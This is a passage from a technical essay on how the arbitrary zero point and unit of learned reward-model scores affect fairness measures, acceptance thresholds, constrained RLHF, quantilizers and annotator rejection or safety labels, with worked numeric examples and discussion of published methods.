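| Add 3 to group 2 only | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

A fairness ratio depends on the zero of the reward scale but not on its unit. Choices give some evidence about the unit, if the Bradley-Terry model is right about noise, but none about the zero. A developer could therefore make any policy look almost perfectly fair by adding 100 to every score.

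Ouyang, Hu and colleagues avoid this problem in training by applying the index to margins. A margin is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, so any constant added to all rewards for a prompt cancels. Margins also have a meaningful zero, at which the model predicts an even split between the two responses.

However, their evidence that ordinary reward models are unfair does depend on absolute reward levels. They report that responses in a dataset about helpfulness get much higher average rewards than responses in one about harmlessness, and they call this unfair. Comparisons within a prompt don't determine that gap, and they concede in the appendix that absolute rewards for different kinds of data are "generally incomparable". The gap could matter if a developer pooled responses to different prompts and kept those with the highest rewards, but it can't affect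 which response to a given prompt scores highest.

Their fairer reward models did bring the two averages closer together. The training objective depends only on margins and nothing in it directly favours this, so the change must be a side effect of how training altered the network. In a separate test, adding the index to direct training on comparisons raised one model's length-corrected win rate on a standard benchmark from 16.7 to 20.5 per cent. This is evidence of better answers, but it doesn't show that rewards became fairer between people.

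One of their two methods also has a zero-point problem. It maximises the product of the fairness index and a measure of how well the model fits the choices. That measure is an average log probability, which is never positive. Multiplying a negative number by a larger index makes it more negative, so the formula as printed favours less equal margins. The other method adds the two terms and doesn't have this problem.

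### Rewards centred on a reference response

A concave transformation can be safe if it starts from a difference. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

log σ(r − r_ref),

where σ is the logistic function and r_ref is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes r and r_ref equally and cancels. As Wang and colleagues point out, any non-linear transformation of the reward alone would be sensitive to that constant.

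Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that an annotator prefers the response to the reference. Wang and colleagues wanted responses that are both helpful and harmless, and counted a response as good on either quality if it beat the reference on that quality. If the two judgements are independent, the probability of being good on both is the product of the two probabilities, in effect a Nash product, and the sum of the transformed rewards is its logarithm. Unlike the learned rewards, these probabilities have a meaningful zero.

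The transformation also gives diminishing returns. If one response beats the reference 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time, training on raw rewards with β = 1 favours the second over the first by a factor of 10, relative to the reference policy. With transformed rewards, the factor is only 1.01.

But the result now depends on the choice of reference, as it did on C0 before. Suppose we treat the two groups as the two qualities. If the reference response scores 0 for both groups, the products for A, B and C are 0.73, 0.84 and 0.70, so B ranks first. If it scores 5 for both, they are 0.0090, 0.0057 and 0.0021, so A ranks first. Far below the reference, log σ(r − r_ref) is close to r − r_ref, so adding the transformed rewards ranks responses by the plain sum. Far above it, the function is close to −exp(−(r − r_ref)), which favours the worse-off group much more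 strongly.

Wang and colleagues treat the reference as a setting to tune. For harmlessness alone, their references were variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the untuned model's rewards on the same prompt. When they combined the two qualities, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the median for picking the best of several samples, and to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning, where the best weighted sum had given helpfulness more weight. Lowering the reference for one quality makes that quality easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on the other.

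More responses beat the untuned model's median on both qualities with the combined method than with a weighted sum of raw rewards. The test suits the method, since both define success as beating a reference on each quality, though a separate, larger reward model judged the responses. In an experiment on helpfulness alone, which bears more directly on the zero point, setting the reference to 0 for every prompt gave worse results than using untransformed rewards. Centring the rewards without taking the logarithm made no difference, as expected if constants cancel.

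### Kolm-Pollak welfare on learned rewards

Kolm-Pollak welfare ranks options by minus the sum of exp(−γ × score). It favours the worse-off without a reference response or a positive constant. It works for negative scores, and its ranking stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. If one group scores a point below another, a small gain for it counts exp(γ) times as much as the same gain for the other group, wherever the two are on the scale. Under Nash welfare, the corresponding ratio is the higher score divided by the lower, so with the same one-point gap it shrinks as both scores rise.

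For small differences around a score of v, Nash welfare behaves like Kolm-Pollak with γ = 1/v. In Zhong and colleagues' simulation, a C0 of 8.5 therefore corresponds to a γ of about 0.11, and a C0 of 38 to about 0.026. A developer who used Kolm-Pollak would have to choose γ openly. In the two-group example, B wins if γ is above about 0.28 and A wins if it is below.

The Bradley-Terry model can also be written in terms of strengths, where a response's strength is exp(r). Applying an isoelastic rule with α = −γ to strengths gives the same ranking as applying Kolm-Pollak to rewards. Strengths are always positive and are determined up to a positive multiplicative constant, so they suit the isoelastic family in a way that rewards don't. Nash welfare on strengths gives the same ranking as the sum of rewards.

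However, this approach requires a fixed unit of reward. B wins with γ at 0.5, but A would have won with the same γ if less careful annotators had made every fitted reward half as large.

Kolm-Pollak still needs a common zero point for the groups. Adding c to group 2's scores multiplies that group's term by exp(−γc), so an unknown difference between the groups' zero points acts as an unknown weight on one of them. With γ = 1, a shift of 3 cuts group 2's weight to about a twentieth. At this γ, B wins only if the constant added to group 2's scores is between about −1.3 and 1.7, a range exactly as wide as the range for maximin.

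## Thresholds, constraints and satisficing

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change which response scores highest, but it can change which responses score high enough to be accepted. Any rule with a fixed cut-off, such as "accept a response that scores at least 2", therefore depends on the zero point even when there is only one reward model.

Developers use cut-offs in three ways. A filter rejects outputs that score too low, for example before they reach a user or enter a training set. A constraint requires one reward to reach a set level while the developer maximises another, for example to find the most helpful policy that is harmless enough. With a stopping rule, the developer generates responses one at a time and accepts the first that is good enough. Accepting a good-enough option instead of searching for the best is called satisficing, an idea from Herbert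 Simon's work on human decisions in the 1950s.

The table shows the results of a filter and a constraint in the two-group example. The filter requires a score of at least 2 from both groups. The constraint requires at least 2 from group 2, and the best remaining response for group 1 is chosen.

| Change to the scores | Responses that pass the filter | Choice under the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | B | B |
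| Add 1 to both groups | A, B and C | A |
| Subtract 1 from both groups | None | C |
| Add 3 to group 2 | A and B | A |

Adding the same constant to every score does not change maximin's choice, but it changes both results here. Raising every score by c has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by c. If the policy can randomise, an unknown constant directly transfers points between groups under the constraint. Group 1's expected score is 7 minus twice group 2's, so adding c to group 2's scores, for c between −1 and 1, gives group 1 another 2c points.

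With a stopping rule, the constant also affects how many attempts the model makes. Suppose a model writes A, B and C equally often and stops when group 1's score reaches 2. A and B pass, so the model makes 1.5 attempts on average. If group 1's scores were 2 points lower, only A would pass and the average would be 3 attempts. If they were 4 points lower, none would pass and the model would never stop.

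### Cut-offs that move with their model

The zero point doesn't matter if a developer sets the threshold using labelled responses scored by one fixed reward model. Chehade and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, set a threshold for harmlessness this way. They generated 20 responses to each prompt and scored them with an existing reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. They divided this range into six equal bins, with the same number of responses in each, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response was harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so they set the threshold at −12.

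If the reward model had added 100 to every score, the same labels would have put the threshold at 88, and the same responses would have passed. The threshold gets its meaning from GPT-4's judgements, which are about single responses and not about pairs. A developer can also use such labels to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration step of this kind for uses such as safety gating. One common curve is

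P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score))).

If every score rises by k, refitting the curve lowers a by bk and leaves every probability as it was.

The threshold can fail when the developer uses it where the labels no longer apply. If a retrained model has a different constant, the old threshold might accept nearly everything or nearly nothing, even though the new model ranks responses just as accurately. Testing accuracy on pairs wouldn't reveal the change, but testing the threshold on new labelled responses would. A threshold for one group's reward model also doesn't show where to set the threshold for another group's, because each model has its own constant.

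### One cut-off for many prompts

A threshold can also fail within a single fixed model, because comparisons leave a free constant C(x) for each prompt. Suppose the model's score is u(x, y) + C(x), where u measures quality on a scale that means the same for every prompt. A response then passes a cut-off of t if

u(x, y) ≥ t − C(x).

So the standard varies with the prompt. For example, two prompts might each have responses of quality 1, 2 and 3, with the cut-off set at 2. If C(x) is 1 for the first prompt and −1 for the second, all three responses to the first prompt pass, but only the best response to the second does.

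Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, measured how much this matters when developers select training data by pooling responses to many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. They tested six reward models, three trained on comparisons and three on ratings of single responses. In one dataset, HelpSteer2, people's average ratings differed between prompts by no more than chance would produce. But differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variation in the models' scores. A single cut-off score on that dataset would therefore be much stricter for some prompts than for others, with no basis in the ratings.

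They also applied cut-offs from one dataset to another. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30 per cent of the responses in half of the original HelpSteer dataset kept 26 to 35 per cent in the other half, but 46 to 60 per cent in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may be legitimate, since the two datasets have different responses, raters and rating procedures. A cut-off designed to limit the share of unhelpful responses was more stable, with that share staying within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

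Removing the constants does not always improve selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30 per cent. On HelpSteer, where some prompts did have better-rated responses than others, this lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The model with the largest drop had learned from comparisons alone, so its constants carried useful information that its training objective did not require. It may have learned features of good answers that apply across prompts, but training on comparisons does not guarantee that another model will do the same.

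Data about levels gave better results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with and without a term that pulled each prompt's average score towards its average human rating. With the larger of two base models, the term raised the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.12 points. Assigning the average ratings to the wrong prompts removed the benefit. The model trained without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1 against 75.3 per cent of pairs), so the usual test of a reward model would have favoured it even though it selected worse data.

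### Stopping relative to the prompt

A developer can avoid a fixed threshold by comparing each response with others to the same prompt. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, do this to decide how many responses a language model should generate before returning the best. They treat each response as a box that costs c to open and contains a random reward v. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best rule is to stop once a reward reaches the level τ at which another attempt is only just worth its cost:

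average of max(v − τ, 0) = c.

Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt raises τ by the same amount, so the rule still stops at the same response. The rule doesn't need a meaningful zero point, but it requires rewards and computing costs to be in the same unit.

Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert rewards into acceptance rates. Their benchmark κ is the 99th percentile of the rewards that the language model's own responses to the prompt would get, which they estimate as the responses come in. A response with reward v has an acceptance rate of

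2 × exp(v) / (exp(v) + exp(κ)), up to a maximum of 1.

A response at the benchmark has a rate of 1, and one that is a point below it has a rate of 0.54. Adding a constant to every reward shifts v and κ equally, so it cancels. The developer can set a value for an accepted response and a cost per attempt, or stop at a target rate such as 0.9.

In tests with four language models, two reward models and 200 prompts, this method needed 15 to 35 per cent fewer responses than generating a fixed number to reach the same average acceptance rate, when that rate was 0.75 or more. But "acceptable" here means close to the best that this language model is likely to write. Even if all its answers to a medical question are dangerous, the top 1 per cent have an acceptance rate of 1.

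### Constraints on a second reward

Chehade and colleagues use their threshold of −12 as a constraint while a language model generates text. At each step, their method, SITAlign, considers ten candidates for the next token (a word or part of one) and samples possible continuations to estimate the final rewards. It then chooses between the candidates to maximise the main reward, with a KL penalty, while keeping the expected second reward above its threshold. It does this by adding the second reward to the main one with a weight that depends on how hard the constraint is to meet.

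The constraint applies to an average score, but the threshold was based on labels of individual responses. A policy that scored −2 on half its responses and −22 on the other half would average −12, but the second half would fall in the range where GPT-4 more often judged responses harmful.

Chehade and colleagues compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with a baseline model's, and the score was the percentage of wins and ties. With the harmlessness threshold at −12, SITAlign's score for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than the weighted sum's. In a task that combined helpfulness with humour, with a humour threshold of −0.5, the advantage was about 10 per cent. The weighted sum scored higher on harmlessness and humour, so a weighting that favoured helpfulness more might have narrowed the gap. Raising the harmlessness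 threshold improved harmlessness slightly and reduced helpfulness, and beyond a certain point harmlessness stopped improving. This supports the idea that increasing the second reward isn't always worthwhile.

The thresholds of −12 for harmlessness and −0.5 for humour come from different reward models, so they don't show that the method demanded more humour than harmlessness. The choice of −12 also depends on the prompts, but Chehade and colleagues used the same threshold for all of them. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the harmlessness reward model's average score for each prompt, half of the responses it selected from HelpSteer changed.

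Moving the threshold along with the scores should leave the method's behaviour unchanged, but their shortcut for calculating the weight breaks this. With one constrained reward considered alone and a KL weight of 1, the published formula reduces to

weight = (threshold − average reward) / (average squared reward).

Suppose the possible rewards are group 2's 1, 2 and 3, equally likely, and the threshold is 2.5. The formula gives a weight of 0.5/4.67, or 0.11. Adding 3 to the rewards and the threshold leaves the constraint the same, but the formula then gives 0.5/25.67, or 0.02. The exact weight is 0.83 in both cases. The error comes from approximating the normalising sum Z instead of its logarithm. Approximating the logarithm would make the formula divide by the variance of the rewards, which doesn't change when a constant is added. One of the paper's theorems has a related weakness. It assumes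 that no reward is below zero, but the paper's harmlessness scores were never above zero.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, use thresholds for a different purpose. Training a policy on an imperfect reward first improves the policy's real quality, then reduces it as the policy learns to exploit the reward's mistakes. They call the reward level at which quality starts to fall the proxy point, and they train the policy to reach that level without exceeding it.

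They fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. METEOR measures how closely a reply matches the wording of a reference reply, and the intent score is 1 if a classifier assigns both replies to the same category, such as a question, and 0 otherwise. To stand in for human judgement, they averaged six other measures of wording and variety, which they chose because this average fell when training went too far. They trained policies on each reward alone, then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both. They used thresholds of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

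The two most successful methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original model. One required each reward to reach its threshold, and the other required each reward to equal it. Both produced higher quality than training on a fixed weighted sum, and requiring equality did slightly better by the end of training. Thresholds 10 per cent higher or lower gave worse results. So did thresholds found by considering each reward separately, because the two rewards are correlated.

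These thresholds have a meaning outside the experiment because METEOR and the intent score don't come from comparisons. An average intent score of 0.48 means that 48 per cent of replies had the right intent, whichever language model wrote them. "10 per cent higher" also makes sense on such a scale, though it wouldn't for a learned reward. Whether 0.48 is the best place to stop depends on the language model, the data and the measure of quality.

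*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a learned reward model and located that model's own proxy point by training without a KL penalty and checking the results against a separate gold model. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that adjusts the thresholds during a single training run, using repeated measurements of quality. Both approaches tie the threshold to the current reward model, but they also need judgements from another source.

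### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, presented at a workshop in 2016, satisfice by rank. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probability under the base distribution. This is meant to get better results than the base distribution while avoiding the strange strategies a maximiser might find. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe but a search for the most extreme apple might not be.

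A quantilizer still has a cut-off, but the base distribution sets it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines this cut-off as the lowest utility that actions from the base distribution exceed with probability at most q. Adding a constant to every utility shifts the cut-off by the same amount, so the same actions pass. Suppose the base distribution gives A a probability of 80 per cent and B and C 10 per cent each. A quantilizer that uses the top 20 per cent by group 2's scores picks B or C with equal probability, whatever constant we add to the scores.

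A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that the expected harm from using the top 10 per cent is therefore at most 10 times that from using the base distribution. For the top 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q at 10 per cent causes one at most once in 100,000.

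A quantilizer's guaranteed limit on expected cost needs a zero point for cost, though not for utility. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of −1, which is a benefit. Their expected cost is 0, so a limit of 10 times that is also 0, but a quantilizer could pick only actions with a cost of 1. The guarantee holds only if no action has a cost below zero.

A quantilizer ranks options only against each other, so it can't detect when all of them are bad. If a language model's responses to a request are all harmful, the quantilizer returns one from the least harmful 10 per cent. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. How well a quantilizer works depends on its base distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trustworthy one would come from.

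Ranks can also replace a floor when there are several groups. We could reject any response that is some group's least favourite, which leaves only B in the example, whatever constant we add to either group's scores. But if someone adds a gibberish response that both groups rank last, A, B and C all pass. The result now depends on which responses are being compared instead of on the zero point.

### Having enough

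A constraint on one group's reward resembles sufficientarianism, a theory of justice that Harry Frankfurt set out in the 1980s. The theory holds that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. In the standard version, as Knight (2021) describes it in *Enough Is Too Much*, bringing people up to the threshold, or as close to it as possible, takes absolute priority over other distributive goals. Similarly, the developer must meet the constraint's floor before improving anything else.

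Sufficientarians disagree about how to compare outcomes when not everyone can have enough. One approach counts the people who reach the threshold, and another adds up how far people fall short of it. *Critical-level Sufficientarianism* (Kamaga, Cato and Bossert, 2021) bases its principles on each person's gain or loss relative to the threshold, after a transformation. The table shows the total shortfall in the two-group example for different levels of "enough".

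| Level of "enough" | A | B | C | Smallest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | A or B |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | A |

If we keep "enough" at 5 and add 3 to everyone's scores, the shortfalls match those in the row for 2, and the choice changes from A to B. For a philosopher, "enough" is a level of well-being, such as having sufficient food and clean water, and relabelling the scale doesn't change it.

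Because the threshold has absolute priority, small errors in setting it can cause large losses. With a floor of 2 for each group, a response that scores (500, 1.9) loses to B, which scores (3, 2). Knight objects to standard sufficientarianism partly because it ignores the size of the advantages that people above the threshold give up. Learned rewards raise a further problem, because adding an arbitrary 0.1 to group 2's scores would reverse the decision.

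A sufficientarian who only counts the groups with enough needs less information than someone who applies maximin, because they need to know which score means "enough" for each group but not which group is worse off. If a developer finds that score separately for each group and updates it whenever the group's reward model changes, adding a constant to either group's scores doesn't change the count. Adding up shortfalls would also require a common unit. To find the score, the developer has to ask annotators about single responses as well as pairs, for example by letting them reject everything on offer or label a response as safe or unsafe.

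## Fixing zero with extra questions to annotators

Comparing A with B and C can't show whether group 2's scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 4, 5 and 6, but asking annotators whether A is good enough on its own can. Suppose a score of zero means that people are as likely to reject a response as to accept it. Members of group 2 would then reject A 27 per cent of the time under the first set of scores and 2 per cent of the time under the second, so their answers would be evidence against at least one set. The question asked determines what zero means and whether the answers also fix the unit.

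### Rejecting everything on offer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add an outside option to ordinary comparisons. An annotator sees one or more responses to a prompt, and either picks the best or rejects them all. The model comes from economists' work on consumer choice, where a shopper can usually leave without buying anything. It extends the Gumbel-noise account of the Bradley-Terry model by treating rejection as one more option with its own utility. Write u(y) for the utility of response y and u₀ for the utility of rejecting everything. The probability of choosing y is

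exp(u(y)) / [exp(u₀) + the sum of exp(u) over all the responses shown].

Now define the reward R(y) as u(y) − u₀ and divide the top and bottom by exp(u₀). This gives

P(choose y) = exp(R(y)) / [1 + the sum of exp(R)]

P(reject everything) = 1 / [1 + the sum of exp(R)].

The first probability divided by the second is exp(R(y)), so

R(y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject everything).

A response's reward is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. With enough choices, we can estimate both probabilities, so we don't have to choose a constant to add to the rewards. If group 2's rewards for A and B are 1 and 2, its members choose A 24 per cent of the time and B 67 per cent, and reject both 9 per cent of the time. The logarithm of 0.67/0.09 is about 2, which is B's reward. The unit of reward still comes from the assumed noise, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

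Zero here means the annotator's rejection threshold for that prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about answers to factual questions than about poems, so the threshold varies with the prompt, and they don't estimate it separately. A reward of 1 for either a medical answer or a poem therefore means that it is one point above the minimum people would accept for that prompt. A single cut-off at zero then makes sense across prompts, although the quality needed to reach it varies.

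Rho and Lee tested the method with simulated annotators. They trained a small language model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then gave it the openings of negative reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and any score above zero counted as acceptable. To simulate a choice, they added Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of 0 for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 such choices.

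Their first finding is that best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and returns the one with the highest estimated reward, produces more false acceptances as N rises. A false acceptance is an unacceptable response that the reward model scores above zero. As N rose from 1 to 32, the number of false acceptances rose from 104 to 210, even though the average true score improved. If a prompt is so hard that nearly every response is bad, each extra response makes it more likely that the reward model overrates one, and best-of-N picks the most overrated response.

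The remedy is to generate responses in batches and stop once the best so far passes a cut-off, which can be set for reliability or for speed. The version set for reliability raises the cut-off as the number of responses grows. Suppose 96 per cent of single responses to hard prompts score below zero. The cut-off after 16 responses is then the score that 99.7 per cent of single responses fall below, so the best of 16 still has a 96 per cent chance of failing. With two batches of 16, this version reduced false acceptances from 210 under ordinary best-of-32 to 63, but the share of acceptable responses that passed also fell, from 95.4 to 65.7 per cent. The version set for speed keeps the cut-off at zero. It reduced the average time from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds but had 225 false acceptances, slightly more than ordinary best-of-32, so the gain in reliability must come from the higher cut-off, not the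 batches.

The simulation shows that the fitted zero is useful when the choice model is correct. The noise was exactly Gumbel, and rejection had a true score of 0 for every prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether people reject responses consistently or whether the method works when thresholds vary.

Rejection data can put zero in the wrong place in at least three ways. A developer may rebalance the data because annotators reject far more often than they choose any one response. Let Q be the true share of choices that an option receives and H its share after rebalancing. The fitted reward for response i is then too high by

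log(H(i)/Q(i)) − log(H(0)/Q(0)),

where option 0 is rejection. If annotators reject both responses 60 per cent of the time and choose each of them 20 per cent of the time, making all three shares equal adds log 3, or 1.1, to both rewards. Their order doesn't change, but a response with a true reward of −0.5 now seems acceptable at 0.6. Rho and Lee advise leaving the shares alone, since frequent rejection is a sign that the language model needs more training.

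The model also assumes that the errors for different responses are independent. If an annotator sees one response with a reward of 0, the model predicts rejection half the time, but adding a near-copy of that response lowers the predicted rejection rate to a third. The near-copy gives a real annotator no new reason to accept, so they might still reject both half the time and pick each a quarter of the time. The fitted reward of each would be log(0.25/0.5), or −0.69, instead of 0. Language models often give similar answers to the same prompt, so this error could be common.

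Third, people decline to choose for other reasons. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory behind direct training on comparisons to people who abstain because two options are hard to compare. In one example, voters choosing between two keynote speakers with very different profiles may abstain even if they would accept either speaker. Suppose annotators choose each of two responses 45 per cent of the time and reject both 10 per cent of the time, which gives each a reward of 1.5. If they also start abstaining a fifth of the time because they can't compare the two, and the developer counts this as rejection, each reward falls to 0.25. Separate buttons for "neither is good enough" and "I can't compare them" would avoid this.

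Some developers already collect rejections but discard them. Annotators for the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset could mark both responses as invalid, but its makers removed those samples before training, according to Rho and Lee.

### Safe and unsafe labels

Annotators can also label each response separately. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used such labels to train a language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit. Annotators first checked every response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the labels trained a cost model, which gives more harmful responses higher scores.

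For each pair, the cost model's loss has the usual Bradley-Terry term for which response is more harmful, plus a term for each response's label:

−log σ(s × C(y)),

where C(y) is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. The first term depends only on a difference in costs, but the label terms depend on the costs themselves. They push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it. Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero. Nobody has to write that response. With labels alone, the best-fitting cost would be the log-odds that annotators label the response harmful, the same form as the reward from an outside option.

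The zero has a different meaning here, however, because these annotators applied a written standard rather than the personal one an annotator applies when rejecting everything. The researchers checked at least 10 per cent of each batch and required 90 per cent agreement with their own judgements, so the boundary is more consistent but reflects the researchers' standard.

Dai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca in three rounds, with new data each time. The cost models correctly ranked 74 to 76 per cent of test pairs and correctly classified 85 to 96 per cent of responses as safe or unsafe. The share of the language model's responses that annotators flagged as harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 per cent. Each part of the cost model seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the cost model with a safety classifier's output, training improved harmlessness much less. Without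 the labels, they had no limit to enforce and had to combine helpfulness and harm with a fixed weight, which gave worse results.

The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. If the model is well calibrated, a cost of −3 means a 5 per cent chance of a harmful label. As with SITAlign, though, the limit applies only to the average.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five harmless responses give ten comparisons but only five labels. If all the costs start at zero, the response ranked most harmful gets a downward push of 0.5 from its label and an upward push of 2 from its four comparisons. Its cost therefore rises above zero, even though annotators labelled it harmless.

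This argument counts each label once, but the loss in Dai and colleagues' paper includes both labels every time a pair appears, so each response's label counts as often as its comparisons. For the most harmful response, the label's downward push on the cost then starts out equal to the comparisons' upward push, and becomes the stronger of the two as soon as the costs of the other four fall. Even if each label counts only once, the labels and comparisons don't contradict each other, because costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy all of them. A safe response could still end up above zero if training stopped early or a penalty kept the costs small.

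Pandit and colleagues have more direct evidence that the zero can be wrong. The cost model gave 0.70 to a refusal, apparently because the refusal used the words "dangerous and unethical" to describe social engineering. Their own cost model learns only from harmful and harmless labels, and they report that it agrees with human judgements about 92 per cent of the time. Its output has a clear zero point, but the labels don't show which of two safe responses is safer. Dai and colleagues' test with a classifier suggests that this information helps training.

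### Desirable and undesirable labels

Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) also learns from labels on single responses, but it doesn't use them to locate zero. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO needs only a label marking a response as desirable or undesirable, and it trains the policy without a separate reward model. Its reward r is log(policy / reference policy), which is the reward from direct training on comparisons without the factor β.

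The method maximises σ(β(r − z₀)) for desirable responses and σ(β(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones, where β controls how quickly these values level off. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the current policy from the reference policy, which equals the average reward of the current policy's own responses.

Annotators don't provide the reference point, z₀. In practice, the algorithm estimates it within each small training batch by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts, averaging the rewards, and replacing a negative average with zero. In the two-group example, when the reference policy gives the responses equal probability, the best policy for group 2 has a reference point of 0.27, and only C has a reward above it. That policy is the same whether group 2's scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 4, 5 and 6, so the reference point can't show how well the group is served.

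The shape of the loss also discards information about level. Suppose a share p of people label a response desirable, and write t for β(r − z₀). With equal weights on the two labels, the average value is

pσ(t) + (1 − p)σ(−t) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)σ(t).

For any p above one half, this keeps rising as t rises. A response that 51 per cent of people want and one that 99 per cent want both get pushed upwards, though the second push is much stronger. By contrast, the logarithmic loss in Safe RLHF is smallest when σ(t) equals p, so it recovers the share. The weights on the two labels can also move the threshold away from one half. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a weight of 10 to 15 on desirable labels when undesirable ones are ten times as common. With a weight of 10, KTO pushes a response upwards if more than one label in eleven is desirable.

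KTO matched or beat direct training on comparisons for models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, it scored 53.5 per cent on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, against 40.0 for direct training. Without the reference point, KTO's score fell to 49.5, and its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell by 3.6 points. The reference point therefore helps training, but these results don't show that it matches the line people draw between good and bad. Most of the labels came from comparisons, under what Ethayarajh and colleagues call the naive assumption that the preferred response is desirable and the other undesirable. The better of two terrible answers would therefore be labelled desirable. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies KTO to diffusion language models and keeps a similar reference point.

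### Ratings with several levels

A rating scale gives more information than a yes-or-no question because each boundary between ratings is a separate threshold. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) model people's judgements of a response as a bell curve with average r and standard deviation s, both of which can differ between responses. Comparisons alone can't fix the origin or the unit in this model, because adding a constant to every r, or multiplying every r and s by the same positive number, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. They prove that two boundaries, such as those between bad, normal and good, are enough to fix both.

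Call the boundaries τ₁ and τ₂. Let z₁ be the number of standard deviations by which r exceeds τ₁, which follows from the share of judgements above that boundary, and define z₂ in the same way. Then r − τ₁ = s × z₁ and r − τ₂ = s × z₂, so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose we set the boundaries at −1 and 1. If 93 per cent of people rate a response at least normal and 31 per cent rate it good, z₁ is 1.5 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 1 and r is 0.5. If the shares are 77 and 40 per cent, s is 2 and r is still 0.5. The second response divides opinion more but is just as good on average. The numbers −1 and 1 are a convention, but they now mark boundaries between labels that annotators have used. The distance between these boundaries sets the unit, instead of the amount of noise, so careless judgements raise s without shrinking the gaps between average rewards. This assumes that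 the bell curve is the right shape and that the boundaries are the same for every prompt.

Fang and colleagues took scores from existing reward models or from detailed ratings by judges, often other language models, rather than collecting such ratings from people for this purpose. They subtracted the average over the training set, so their zero is the average score rather than a standard that annotators chose. They then placed the two boundaries so that equal shares of responses fell below the lower one and above the upper one. A fixed share of responses therefore counts as bad even if all of them are excellent. The method still improved reward models and the policies trained on them across four datasets.

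Human ratings have their own weaknesses. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask questions about research papers, annotators began by rating questions from 1 to 5 for effort, evidence and grounding. A quarter of the way through, over 85 per cent of the ratings were 1 or 5. When people rarely use the middle of a scale, its boundaries all divide the responses at nearly the same place, so z₁ and z₂ in the formula above are almost equal and small errors in the shares cause large errors in s. The ratings then show little more than whether a response is good or bad. People may also use the same label for different levels of quality, which matters when comparing ratings from different people.

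### Payments

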